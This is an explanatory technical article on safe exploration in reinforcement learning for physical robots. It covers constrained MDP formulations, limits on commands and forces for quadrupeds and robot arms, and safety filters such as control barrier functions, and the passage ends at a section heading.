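# Safe exploration methods for reinforcement learning on physical robots

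## What does it mean for a robot to learn by trial and error safely?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns a task by acting, receiving a numerical score for the result and adjusting its behaviour to raise that score. To find better behaviour, the system must explore, which means trying actions whose outcomes are uncertain. Safe exploration means doing this without causing harm, or while keeping harm below an agreed level. On a physical robot, the harm is usually concrete, such as a fall, a collision or a motor driven past its limit.

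In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) surveyed work going back to the 1970s and divided it into methods that change what the learner optimises and methods that change how it explores. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) included safe exploration in a short list of practical research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and described it as arguably the most studied of them. One of their examples was a robot helicopter that flies into the ground while learning.

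### A walking robot as an example

Suppose a four-legged robot has to learn to walk across a mat, and fifty times a second its computer reads the joint angles, the joint speeds and the tilt of the body. These readings are treated as the state, though strictly the state also includes things the sensors don't measure, such as how slippery the mat is. The computer then chooses an action, here a target angle for each of the twelve leg motors. A program computes the reward, which might be the distance covered since the last reading minus a small penalty for electricity used. The rule that turns states into actions is called the policy, and in current work it is usually a neural network.

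Each attempt, called an episode, lasts twenty seconds (a thousand readings) unless the robot falls first. A person or a machine then puts the robot back at the start of the mat, which is called a reset.

Immediate reward is a poor guide to whether an action was good, since a long stride may gain ground now and tip the robot over half a second later. Most algorithms therefore estimate a value function, the total reward that the policy can expect from a given state onwards:

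$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \;\Big|\; \text{start in } s,\ \text{follow } \pi \right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random outcomes, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps ahead counts for about 37% of an immediate one. If a stride turns out better than the value function predicted, the training algorithm shifts the policy towards it, and otherwise away from it. Ordinary reinforcement learning aims only to raise the expected return, which is the average of $V^{\pi}$ over the possible starting states.

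To learn by trial and error, a robot has to vary what it does, or it would repeat one gait and gather no evidence about others. Training algorithms therefore add exploration noise to the policy's output. If the policy outputs 30 degrees for a knee, the computer might command 33 or 28. Another common method, epsilon-greedy, replaces the policy's choice with a random action a small fraction of the time. Neither method accounts for risk, and García and Fernández point out that epsilon-greedy exploration can make a learning helicopter crash constantly.

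### What changes on hardware

In a simulator, a fall does no damage and the program just starts the next episode, so researchers have let agents fail many times. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), which cites work by Saunders and colleagues from 2017, a standard deep reinforcement learning agent makes on the order of a million catastrophic mistakes during training, such as jumping off a cliff in a game. If a physical robot fell a million times and needed one minute to reset after each fall, the resets alone would take almost two years.

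Besides wasting time, a fall ends data collection. A robot that topples after two seconds records a hundred time steps instead of a thousand, all from its first strides, so its policy gets no practice at the later part of the walk. A fall can also change the robot. If a gear cracks, the data collected earlier no longer match the machine, and the learning algorithm has no obvious way to detect this. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai et al., 2025), a survey of robots that insert, grind, cut or massage, includes the surroundings and any people nearby among what exploration can harm. In these tasks, a short spike of force at first contact, or steady pressure that is slightly too high, can do damage even if nothing falls over.

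Amodei and colleagues suspected that smarter exploration could make trial and error more dangerous, since a strategy that follows one exploratory plan over a long stretch can do more harm than random jitter. Small random errors in a knee angle tend to cancel out, but repeated steps toward the edge of a mat add up and can take the robot off it.

### Writing safety down

The simplest way to discourage falls is to subtract points from the reward for each one. But this lets a policy trade falls for speed, so one that falls often may still score higher than a more careful one if it runs quickly enough. Most published methods instead record constraint violations, which are any events or states that the designers have declared unacceptable, in a separate signal called the cost, and limit that signal directly.

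The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Eitan Altman set out in 1999. As Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, present it, here in simpler notation, the learner has to choose its policy so as to

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \right] \quad \text{while keeping} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\, c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \dots \right] \le d$$

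where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and $d$ the safety budget, the largest expected total cost that the designers will accept. There can be several costs, each with its own budget.

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ means that the constraint limits the average cost over episodes, not the cost of any single episode. Suppose that a crash costs 1 and ends the episode, everything else costs 0, there is no discounting, and the budget is 0.05. A policy that crashes in one episode out of twenty meets this constraint exactly, even though it will crash about 50 times over 1,000 episodes. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explicitly notes that such a constraint applies only to the average, and adds that experimenters can only estimate that average from a finite number of trajectories.

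The same paper separates two probabilities that are easy to confuse, the chance that its safety guarantee holds and the chance of a crash. Its theorem holds with high probability over the randomness of learning, but it guarantees only that the expected cost stays within budget. If the guarantee is 99% and the budget is 0.05, there is a 99% chance that every policy the robot runs averages at most 0.05 crashes per episode. The robot could crash 50 times in 1,000 episodes without violating this guarantee.

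Discounting also lets a robot meet its safety constraint while failing often, because late failures add little to the discounted cost. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash at step 500 adds only about 0.007. A robot that fell at that step, ten seconds in, in every episode would therefore stay well within a discounted budget of 0.05.

A different formulation limits the probability that anything goes wrong at all during an episode:

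$$\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}\left(\text{some state } s_0, \dots, s_T \text{ is unsafe}\right) \le \delta$$

If a violation ends the episode and there is no discounting, limiting the probability of a violation is equivalent to a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) that limits the expected number of violations, because that number is either 0 or 1 and its average is the chance of a violation. The two constraints can differ when violations can repeat. Suppose the cost is the number of steps a joint spends beyond its limit. One robot overshoots for one step in 1 of every 20 episodes, and another overshoots for 20 steps in 1 of every 400. Both have an expected cost of 0.05 per episode, but the chance of any violation in an episode is 5% for the first and 0.25% for the second.

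The probability of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number of violations, because the probability of a union of events is at most the sum of their probabilities (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024, *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*). An undiscounted expected-cost budget is therefore a conservative substitute for a limit on that probability, and many researchers use it because the probability limit is hard to optimise directly. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, handled the probability limit directly and transferred the resulting policies from simulation to a humanoid and a small drone. They acknowledge that their practical implementation does not meet all the assumptions of their theory.

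The strictest common formulation requires $c_t \le \xi$ at every step $t$, with probability 1, where $\xi$ is a fixed threshold. This suits motor torque because, as Kushwaha and colleagues note, exceeding an actuator's limit even once can cause irreversible damage, so a limit on the average is of little use. A less strict formulation sets a budget for the total cost in every episode, whereas the CMDP limits it only on average. Stricter constraints generally reduce the achievable reward, as Wachi and colleagues observe, because they rule out more policies. A budget seems reasonable for scuffed feet or brief overshoots, but a poor choice for collisions with people.

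### During learning and afterwards

Any of these constraints can apply to the trained policy or to every policy the robot runs during training. A robot may walk flawlessly after a thousand episodes but have fallen three hundred times in the process. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) points out that learning systems in general may commit harmful acts while they learn, even if the objective correctly penalises every such act and the trained system avoids them all.

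In the CMDP sense, learning is safe if every policy $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$ selected for execution meets the budget. Wendl, As and colleagues observe in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), which introduces SOOPER, that mediocre performance is tolerable while a robot learns but the safety constraint must hold in every episode. Wachi and colleagues' comparison of algorithms shows that several of the best-known CMDP methods, including constrained policy optimization, have no theoretical safety guarantee during training or after convergence. *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that standard methods could not ensure zero violations after convergence even with the budget set to zero.

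A safety guarantee also depends on how researchers count violations. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier algorithms whose guarantees let the total excess over the budget grow with the square root of the number of episodes. The average excess per episode then shrinks towards zero, but a hundred times as many episodes may still bring ten times the total. In one of the paper's own two settings, the measure adds overshoots and undershoots together and counts a negative sum as zero. Cautious late episodes can therefore cancel reckless early ones in the count, even though they don't repair any damage to the robot.

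A robot that learns only from recorded data does not move during training, so it cannot hurt anything. The whole risk comes when it first runs the learned policy.

### Why some knowledge has to come first

When a robot knows nothing about its surroundings or its own body, any first action could be harmless in one possible world and cause damage, such as a snapped leg, in another. The robot has observed nothing that distinguishes the two worlds, so a method that takes the action in the first also takes it in the second. Doing nothing is also an action, and a drone that does nothing drops. Every method therefore risks a safety violation at the first step in some world. The same argument applies later to any action whose consequences the data so far leave open. Avoiding the risk requires a reason to rule out the dangerous world, and at the start that reason cannot come from the robot's own trials.

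García and Fernández point out that a robot exploring at random must visit an undesirable state before anyone can label it undesirable. *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (Ray, Nakahira and Kar, 2024) proves a precise version of this limit for systems whose motion is the sum of an unknown drift and a known effect of the commands. If the system is at the edge of its safe region and the controller observes only the present state, no controller can guarantee zero violations, because for any command there is some drift that carries the system over the edge.

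They also show that a controller can escape using an arbitrarily short record of past states and commands, from which it estimates the drift and corrects for it. But the controller must know the directions in which its commands push the state and have bounds on how strongly they push, and the commands must be able to push the state in every direction. A falling robot rarely has that much control.

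In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied learners guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment. Such a learner can never stop testing possibilities, and under a mild assumption about rewards it ends up, with probability 1, either destroyed or unable to reach the states in which it would be destroyed. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids this result by assuming that every mistake can be undone. The theorem covers a far wider class of environments than any robot will face, so it doesn't predict what will happen to a real robot, but it does show what happens to a learner that rules nothing out. Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose that a mentor explore on the learner's behalf.

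Without enough knowledge to avoid unsafe actions entirely, a robot may still be able to limit the damage. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) gives an algorithm that identifies unsafe actions in a finite expected number of steps but requires some exposure to unsafe events. This may be acceptable for a robot that survives its mistakes.

To avoid the mistakes altogether, designers have to supply some knowledge in advance, most directly a known limit such as a maximum torque or the position of a wall. Amodei and colleagues describe a helicopter with a hard-coded climb that overrides the learned policy near the ground. They argue that this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand.

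A robot can also start from a controller already known to be safe, such as a slow gait. In one setting that Liu and colleagues analyse, the learner knows a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the budget. It runs that policy until its estimates are good enough, then chooses the most promising policy among those that meet the budget even on a pessimistic estimate of cost. With high probability, this keeps every episode's expected cost within the budget, though the proof covers only problems with finitely many states and actions. Their bound on lost reward also grows as the starting policy's expected cost approaches the budget, so a barely safe controller is of limited help.

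A weaker assumption is smoothness, which means that similar actions have similar results. Suppose a stiffness setting of 10 tilts the robot by at most 12 degrees, the limit is 20, and the engineers know that the worst tilt changes by no more than 2 degrees per unit of stiffness. They can then conclude that settings up to 14 are safe without trying them. This conclusion depends on knowing the 2-degree bound in advance.

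Recorded data and simulators can give a robot a lot of knowledge, but both have limits. García and Fernández note that the quality of a teacher's demonstrations limits what a robot can learn from them, and that demonstrations give no guidance in states the teacher never visited. A simulator covers more states but differs from the real machine, a difference called the sim-to-real gap. For simulators, Wendl and colleagues assume a bound on this gap and require a starting policy that meets the budget under every model within the bound. The guarantee no longer holds if the real robot falls outside the bound.

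Good initial knowledge is not enough, because learning takes the robot into states that this knowledge doesn't cover. García and Fernández concluded that a learner also needs a mechanism that keeps it out of catastrophic states while it explores.

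## How much safety comes from limiting what the robot can command?

The simplest knowledge designers can give a robot in advance is a limit on its commands. They can decide that a knee should stay within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of its resting angle, or that a gripper should press with only a few newtons, without predicting how the robot will move across a particular floor. Such limits protect motors and gears well because they directly restrict what damages them, but they do much less to prevent falls.

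### From the policy's output to the motor

Most of the walking robots described below receive target angles from the policy, as in the earlier example, and a much faster and simpler program turns those targets into motor torque. This program is usually a PD controller (for "proportional" and "derivative"), which Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, write as

$$\tau = K_p\,(q^* - q) - K_d\,\dot{q}$$

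where $\tau$ is the torque, $q^*$ the target angle, $q$ the measured angle and $\dot{q}$ the speed of the joint. The first term works like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the second like a damper that resists motion.

Designers can bound the spring term by limiting the gap between the target and actual joint angles. Suppose the spring gain $K_p$ is 20 N·m per radian and the software clips every target to within 0.2 radians of a default pose. If the joint is also within 0.2 radians of that pose, the gap is at most 0.4 radians and the spring term is at most 8 N·m. This bound holds whatever the network outputs, even before training.

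Clipping restricts only the target, so the joint can still leave the band. If the robot lands hard and the ground pushes a joint 0.8 radians away from the default while the target is at the opposite edge of the band, the gap is 1 radian and the spring term is 20 N·m. With $K_d$ = 1, the damping term adds another 10 N·m of resistance if the joint is turning at 10 radians per second. For comparison, the motors of the 12 kg quadruped trained in *Gait in Eight* (Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues, 2025) deliver 9 N·m in normal use and 18 N·m at their peak. A separate cap on torque covers these cases.

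Lowering the gains makes the robot compliant, meaning that its joints give way when something pushes on them. A rate limit caps the change from one command to the next, so that a cap of 0.05 radians per command at 50 commands a second keeps the target from moving faster than 2.5 radians per second. A low-pass filter smooths the commands by mixing each new one, $x_t$, with the previous output:

$$y_t = \alpha x_t + (1-\alpha)\, y_{t-1}$$

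With $\alpha = 0.2$, the filtered command takes five steps to cover two thirds of a sudden change. At 20 commands a second, that is a quarter of a second, which is a long time for a robot that has begun to tip over. In simulation, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine found that filtering also made their quadruped learn less efficiently, which they attributed to the filtered command depending on past actions as well as the current one.

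### Damage from permitted commands

Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, tried ordinary exploration noise on a flexible robot neck positioned by four tendons. They kept the force on each tendon between 10 and 40 N and limited each change to 5 N, so crossing the whole range took at least six commands, or 0.2 seconds. These limits did not restrict how often the force reversed. The noise changed the command thirty times a second, which made the tendons rub against their bearings, and the researchers had to stop the experiment early because the tendons would soon have broken.

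The usual noise is jerky because the algorithm draws it afresh at every step. Raffin and colleagues replaced it with generalized state-dependent exploration, or gSDE, in which the noise is a function of the robot's state:

$$a = \mu(s) + \theta_\epsilon\, z(s)$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is the policy's choice, $z(s)$ is the output of the network's last hidden layer, and $\theta_\epsilon$ is a random matrix that the algorithm redraws only every $n$ steps. Between redraws, the same state receives the same perturbation, so the noise changes smoothly as the robot moves. Setting $n = 1$ brings back the usual jitter, while a very large $n$ leaves too little variety within an episode. In simulation, the method with $n = 8$ reduced a measure of how much commands change from step to step, from 5.1 to 3.9 on a four-legged walker and from 3.6 to 2.4 on a one-legged hopper, without loss of reward.

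On the real neck, they trained one policy with gSDE for two hours and another for the same time with ordinary noise passed through a low-pass filter. Both came within 3 mm of the target position on average, but the filtered policy jittered almost twice as much. They also used gSDE, without a simulator or a filter, to train a quadruped to walk in about eight hours of interaction and a model car to drive round a track in under half an hour.

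Smoother noise reduces wear, but it doesn't keep a robot upright or on the track. A perturbation that lasts for many steps keeps pushing the robot the same way, and Amodei and colleagues suspected that this kind of exploration could do more harm than random jitter. The car still needed a safety driver, whose interventions ended the episode.

### Quadrupeds that learned on their own hardware

In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues trained the Minitaur, a small quadruped with two motors per leg, to walk without simulation. Training took about two hours and about 400 episodes of up to ten seconds each, or 160,000 control steps. The final gait reached 0.32 metres per second. For safety, they set the PD gains low so that the legs would yield, and they smoothed the actions during the first 50 episodes, when the policy was most erratic. They also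 penalized known ways of failing in the reward, namely rolling sideways and folding the front legs under the body.

People had to put the robot back after each fall. Haarnoja and colleagues named this as one of the two most critical remaining problems. The other was the lack of a safety layer that would allow the same training on bigger robots. Soft legs can carry a light machine, but a heavy one needs more torque just to stand, so its torque limit has to be higher.

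*A Walk in the Park* moved to the Unitree A1, a quadruped with three motors per leg, and cut the training time to about 20 minutes. Smith, Kostrikov and Levine let the policy choose target joint angles only near a default pose, within 0.2 radians for one joint of each leg and 0.4 for the other two. In simulation, a policy without this limit made no progress. On the real robot, the limit let them start each run with a minute of random commands.

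The researchers chose the default pose in simulation, then changed it after early trials on hardware. The real robot failed less often with its legs bent more, at thigh and knee angles of 0.9 and −1.8 radians instead of 0.7 and −1.4. The centre of the allowed range of joint angles therefore mattered as well as its width, and they had not found the best centre in simulation.

Limiting each joint to a band does not rule out a fall, because a fall depends on what all the joints do together. In the bent pose, the band lets the knees move anywhere from −1.4 to −2.2 radians. Suppose, for illustration, that each leg has two 20 cm segments and the left and right feet are 30 cm apart. If the left knees go to one end of the band and the right knees to the other, and the thighs turn to keep each foot under its hip, the left legs are about 31 cm tall and the right legs about 18 cm. The body then leans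 by about 22 degrees, although all of the joint targets are within their bands. Smith, Kostrikov and Levine counted a lean of 30 degrees as a failure, and a little sideways speed could tip the body that far. Ruling out such combinations requires a model of how the whole body moves, which safety filters use.

The learning algorithm can also find a harmful sequence of permitted commands if the reward favours it. In early experiments, the A1 learned to dive forward because the reward measured speed in the robot's own frame of reference, and a robot falling onto its head moves fast in the direction its head points. Narrower limits might have made the dive slower, but the fix was to change the reward to count only speed parallel to the ground.

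### What narrow limits cost

A band that helps a robot learn early on can limit its performance later. In *Grow Your Limits*, Smith, Cao and Levine (2023) trained a similar quadruped, the Unitree Go1, with the fixed band for 80,000 steps (about 80 minutes), and its average speed levelled off at 0.44 metres per second. In simulation, the fixed band also capped the speed at about 0.5 metres per second, while a policy with the full joint range eventually did far better, after many more falls. On the real robot, an unrestricted policy moved too violently for them to collect even a small amount of data.

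Their method, APRL, starts with a narrow band and widens it as the robot learns. The band is a penalty in the policy's training objective, so the policy learns to maximise

$$Q(s,a) - \sigma \sum_i \max\left(0,\ |a_i| - \epsilon\right)$$

where $Q$ is the estimated future reward, $a_i$ is the target for joint $i$ measured from the nominal pose, $\epsilon$ is the current half-width of the band, and the weight $\sigma$ is 10. The half-width grows by a constant amount at each step. Meanwhile, a second network learns to predict the robot's next state. If its prediction error exceeds a threshold, for example because the floor has changed, the algorithm cuts the band to 90% of its current width and starts widening it again from there.

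With this schedule the Go1 reached 0.62 metres per second on flat ground. It also crossed grass and a slippery ramp about twice as fast as it did with the fixed-band policy, and a foam mattress almost four times as fast. But with a joint in a rear leg frozen, the fixed-band policy performed much better at first, and the APRL policy caught up only after 3,000 further training steps.

The penalty affects what the policy learns but doesn't clip its commands, so a target outside the band still reaches the PD controller. The band also shrinks only after the robot has encountered something unexpected. In simulation, when the targets were clipped at the same moving limits, the robot fell too often for the method to be usable on hardware. Smith, Cao and Levine acknowledge that their method "does not provide a proper 'safety' mechanism", as it doesn't aim to prevent every failure. They consider this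 acceptable for a small quadruped but possibly a serious problem for a larger one. Each fall lost them 5 to 10 seconds, or 100 to 200 time steps, and caused some physical damage.

*Gait in Eight* gives the clearest count of the falls that remain when commands are limited. Bohlinger and colleagues trained their quadruped with an algorithm that needs less computation, so they could double the command rate to 40 per second. The robot learned to walk forward in 20,000 steps, or 500 seconds of movement. They compared a policy that chose joint targets within a clipped range around a standing pose with one that adjusted the feet within a built-in trotting pattern. For the joint targets, they used a One-Euro filter, which smooths slow movements heavily and fast ones hardly at all. They also added safety triggers that stopped the robot if, for example, a joint came close to the end of its range.

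| Task | What the policy commands | Top speed (m/s) | Falls in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, office floor | Joint targets | 0.85 | 15 |
| Forward, office floor | Changes to a trot | 0.30 | 38 |
| Forward, cobblestones | Joint targets | 0.25 | 19 |
| Forward, cobblestones | Changes to a trot | 0.33 | 39 |
| Any direction, cobblestones | Joint targets | none, it stood still | 6 |
| Any direction, cobblestones | Changes to a trot | 0.25 forward, 0.15 sideways | 43 |

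The fastest policy fell 15 times in 500 seconds of movement, about once every 33 seconds, despite the clipping, the filter and the triggers. The run with the fewest falls was one in which the robot learned to stand still. In simulation, the trotting gait had produced no falls during training. Bohlinger and colleagues attribute the difference on hardware to the safety triggers, which this gait regularly set off, leading to "many unnecessary falls". Stopping the robot mid-stride to protect a joint can make it fall.

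### What replaced learning from scratch

According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), nearly all modern work on locomotion trains the policy in simulation first and then adapts or transfers it to the hardware. The chapter explains that stable gaits typically take tens of millions of interactions, and that long trial and error on a robot causes wear and serious failures and requires constant supervision. The quadrupeds above learned to walk in only 20,000 to 160,000 steps, but their gaits were slow and plain, and Smith, Cao and Levine concede that gaits learned in simulation are better.

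Limits on commands are still used when a policy trained in simulation is fine-tuned on the robot. In *SHOES* (2026), a legged robot with a walking policy from simulation wears footwear that lets it cross ground it could not cross barefoot, such as a slotted surface. Because the shoes change how the robot walks, its policy trains further on the hardware while a component called the SafeBox sampler restricts exploration. Over 30,000 steps, no episode needed an emergency intervention, and the experimenters recorded no boundary violations or damage. The robot also walked backwards faster than it had barefoot with the original policy, which reached only half the commanded speed. The safety record compares well with the 15 to 39 falls in *Gait in Eight*, where the runs learned to walk forward from scratch, but *SHOES* is one adaptation experiment and its policy could already walk. It is hard to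 tell how much the sampler contributed.

### Force limits on robot arms

A robot arm bolted to a table cannot fall, so limits on its commands cover more of what can go wrong. The main danger is pressing too hard. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training arms on real hardware, uses an impedance controller, which makes the gripper behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to a target position. The policy sends a new target ten times a second, and the controller updates the force a thousand times a second:

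$$F = k_p\, e + k_d\, \dot{e} + \text{compensation terms}$$

where $e$ is the gap between the gripper and its target. If a table blocks the gripper while the target keeps moving into the table, $e$ grows and so does the force. SERL therefore limits the gap to $|e| \le \Delta$, which bounds the spring-and-damper force by

$$k_p\,\Delta + 2\,k_d\,\Delta\, f$$

where $f$ is the controller's update rate. The second part is a worst case, in which the gap jumps from one extreme to the other within a single update. With illustrative values of $k_p$ = 1,000 N/m, $k_d$ = 20 N·s/m, $\Delta$ = 5 mm and $f$ = 1,000 updates a second, the spring part is 5 N and the damper part 200 N. In steady contact the gap hardly changes, so the force stays near 5 N. The formal bound is much looser than that, and keeping the real force low depends on targets that don't jump. SERL smooths them before it clips them.

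Limiting the policy's own movements to the same small distance instead would make learning impractical. Fragile parts, such as a connector with thin pins, can require a $\Delta$ of micrometres. A policy that could move only micrometres at a time would need an enormous number of steps to cross the 10 or 20 cm to the socket. The fast controller avoids this problem because it updates a hundred times for each action. In free space the gripper keeps up with its target, so a gap of 5 mm in each update would allow up to 50 cm of travel per action. The limit takes effect only when something blocks the gripper.

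On a Franka Panda arm, SERL learned to insert a circuit-board component in 20 minutes and to route a cable through a clip in 31. Learning to move an object from one bin to another and back took 105 minutes. Training for each task started from 20 human demonstrations, and each final policy succeeded in all 100 test trials. The package's developers call the clipped target crucial for learning tasks that involve contact. A force sensor could in principle do the same job, but they note that it is noisy and hard to calibrate.

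A force limit softens a collision without preventing it. An arm that moves at most 1 cm per step can still reach a glass 15 cm away in fifteen steps and tip it over with very little force. Designers can restrict the gripper to a box-shaped region, but if an obstacle stands between the start and the goal, a box that excludes the obstacle may also exclude the path around it.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, added geometric rules to these limits. Their system, AutoSERL, builds on SERL. It restricts the Franka gripper to 1 cm of movement per step and, for inserting a USB plug, to 3 cm either side of its starting point. It then uses one recorded demonstration as a guide:

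- A window slides forward along the demonstrated path. If the gripper is more than 2 cm from the nearest point in the window, and that point doesn't lie behind it on the path, a motion planner moves the gripper to within 5 mm of the point.
- If the gripper makes less than 5 mm of progress along the path in 20 steps while it is close to the object, the system treats it as stuck. It moves the gripper back to a marked safe point and replays the part of the demonstration that leads to stable contact.
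- Once an episode succeeds with fewer than ten interventions, the system switches off all interventions for the rest of training.

AutoSERL learned six tasks on two robot arms, including inserting plugs, hanging up a spoon and pulling open a drawer. Training took between 8 and 45 minutes per task, and each final policy succeeded in 50 out of 50 trials without interventions. With 20 demonstrations and the same training time, SERL succeeded in 20 out of 50 trials on one task, 6 on another and none on the other four. On five of the six tasks, AutoSERL also trained at least as fast as a method in which a person corrects the robot throughout. In these comparisons, the objects always started in the same place.

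When Liu, Yu and colleagues removed the recovery rule and kept the sliding window, the robot did worse than plain SERL, because the window could lead it into positions close to failure and leave it there. When they never switched the interventions off, performance on the drawer task peaked and then declined, as the policy came to depend on the corrections. But the rule that switches the interventions off does so while the policy is still learning, leaving only the limits on step size, workspace and force to protect the robot.

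The rules keep the gripper close to the demonstrated path, on the assumption that the path is a safe distance from obstacles. This assumption fails if someone moves an obstacle onto the path. The rules also track only the gripper, so the robot's elbow could still hit something. Liu, Yu and colleagues measured successes, training time and interventions, but not collisions or peak forces. Their results are therefore strong evidence that the rules speed up learning, but much weaker evidence that they prevent damage. The researchers also note that a single trajectory gives the robot too little information to recover from many different kinds of failure.

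## Can known limits be enforced at every control step?

A safety filter takes the robot's current state into account, unlike a fixed limit on commands. It uses a model of the robot to predict the result of each command the policy proposes, and replaces the command if it would break a known constraint. With an accurate model, the filter can keep violations close to zero while the robot learns. The protection weakens when the model or the state estimate is wrong, and it fails when no available command is safe.

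### A cart that must brake before a wall

Suppose a cart rolls towards a wall at 1 m/s. Its motor can slow it by at most 2 m/s², and its computer sends a new acceleration command 20 times a second. Under maximum braking $a_{\max}$, a cart moving at speed $v$ travels $v^2/(2a_{\max})$ before it stops, which is 25 cm here.

A filter that rejects only commands that would put the cart into the wall by the next step acts too late. The cart covers 5 cm per step, so the filter does nothing until the wall is about 5 cm away, and full braking from there only slows the cart to about 0.9 m/s before it hits. The crash became unavoidable 20 cm earlier. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control* (Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues, 2026) calls this moment the "point of no return" and counts every state beyond it as unsafe, even though the robot has not yet hit anything.

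The filter must therefore keep the distance $d$ to the wall above the stopping distance, not just above zero. Filters differ mainly in how they find this margin and how abruptly they act as the robot approaches it.

### Correcting a command with one formula

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, learned the necessary model from data. For each quantity that has a limit, such as a position, they predict the next value as

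$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^{\top} a$$

where $a$ is the command and $g(s)$, the output of a small neural network, describes how strongly each part of the command changes the quantity in the current state. Their safety layer then finds the command closest to the policy's choice $a_\pi$ that keeps the prediction at or below the limit $C$. Because the prediction is linear in the command, the answer takes only a few arithmetic operations:

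$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{g^{\top} a_\pi + c - C}{g^{\top} g}\right), \qquad a^* = a_\pi - \lambda\, g$$

If the prediction is within the limit, $\lambda$ is zero and the command passes unchanged. Otherwise, the formula corrects the command. For example, a simpler cart, whose command sets its speed directly, is at 0.85 m and has a limit of 0.90 m. Each command lasts 0.1 s, so $g$ is 0.1. A command of 1 m/s would take the cart to 0.95 m. The formula gives $\lambda = 0.05/0.01 = 5$ and a corrected speed of 0.5 m/s, which takes the cart exactly to 0.90 m.

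This solution assumes that at most one constraint needs correcting at a time. If two do, the layer corrects for the one with the larger $\lambda$, and the corrected action may still violate the other. Dalal and colleagues found the assumption reasonable for avoiding obstacles, since usually only one obstacle is closest.

They tested the layer in four simulated tasks, in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the boundaries. To train $g$, they first ran 1,000 episodes of random commands per task. During the reinforcement learning that followed, none of the ten runs on any task violated a constraint. When they instead penalised the policy for coming near a boundary, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation at each of the six penalty-zone widths they tried. In the spaceship tasks, only the policy with the safety layer learned to reach the target, because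 the others kept crashing before they found it.

The count of zero violations excludes the 1,000 random episodes, which ended whenever the ball or ship crossed a boundary. A physical robot would need some other protection from damage while collecting those data. Dalal and colleagues have in mind industrial systems in which a cautious backup controller takes over at the limits.

The linear prediction is also inaccurate when the robot has inertia, because it predicts no change under a zero command, although a moving cart keeps rolling. Dalal and colleagues compensated by moving the limits inwards by 0.05 on each side of a corridor 1 unit wide. The braking cart would need a margin of 25 cm at 1 m/s but 1 m at 2 m/s, so any fixed margin is either too small at high speed or larger than necessary at low speed.

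### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function makes the margin depend on the state. It is a function $h(s)$ that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. For the braking cart, a suitable choice is $h = d - v^2/(2a_{\max})$, the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. At every state, the robot must have some available command $u$ that satisfies

$$\dot{h}(s,u) \ge -\alpha(h(s))$$

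where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. The inequality lets $h$ shrink, but ever more slowly as it nears zero. At $h = 0$ it cannot shrink at all, so the robot stays inside the set.

For the cart, $\dot{h} = -v(1 + u/a_{\max})$, where $u$ is the commanded acceleration. If $\alpha(h)$ is simply a constant $\alpha$ times $h$, the inequality becomes

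$$u \le a_{\max}\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

With $\alpha$ = 2 per second, a cart still travelling at 1 m/s faces these limits:

| Distance to wall | $h$ | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 m | 0.75 m | 1 m/s² |
| 0.75 m | 0.50 m | 0 (no speeding up) |
| 0.50 m | 0.25 m | −1 m/s² (half braking) |
| 0.25 m | 0 m | −2 m/s² (full braking) |

The filter usually solves a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic program, to find the permitted command closest to the policy's. If the cart comes within 20 cm at 1 m/s, the inequality requires braking at 2.2 m/s², which the motor can't deliver, so the program has no solution.

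Finding $h$ is the difficult part. School physics gives a formula for a cart, but most robots have no such formula. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) describes constructing constraints that respect motor limits as an open problem. When the command sets acceleration, a common recipe is to limit speed in proportion to distance, for example $v \le 2d$. A cart approaching at 2 m/s then starts braking at 1 m, exactly the distance it needs to stop at full braking. At 3 m/s it starts braking at 1.5 m but needs 2.25 m, so it crashes. The recipe is therefore safe for this cart only if something else caps its speed at 2 m/s.

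### Checking that a way to stop exists

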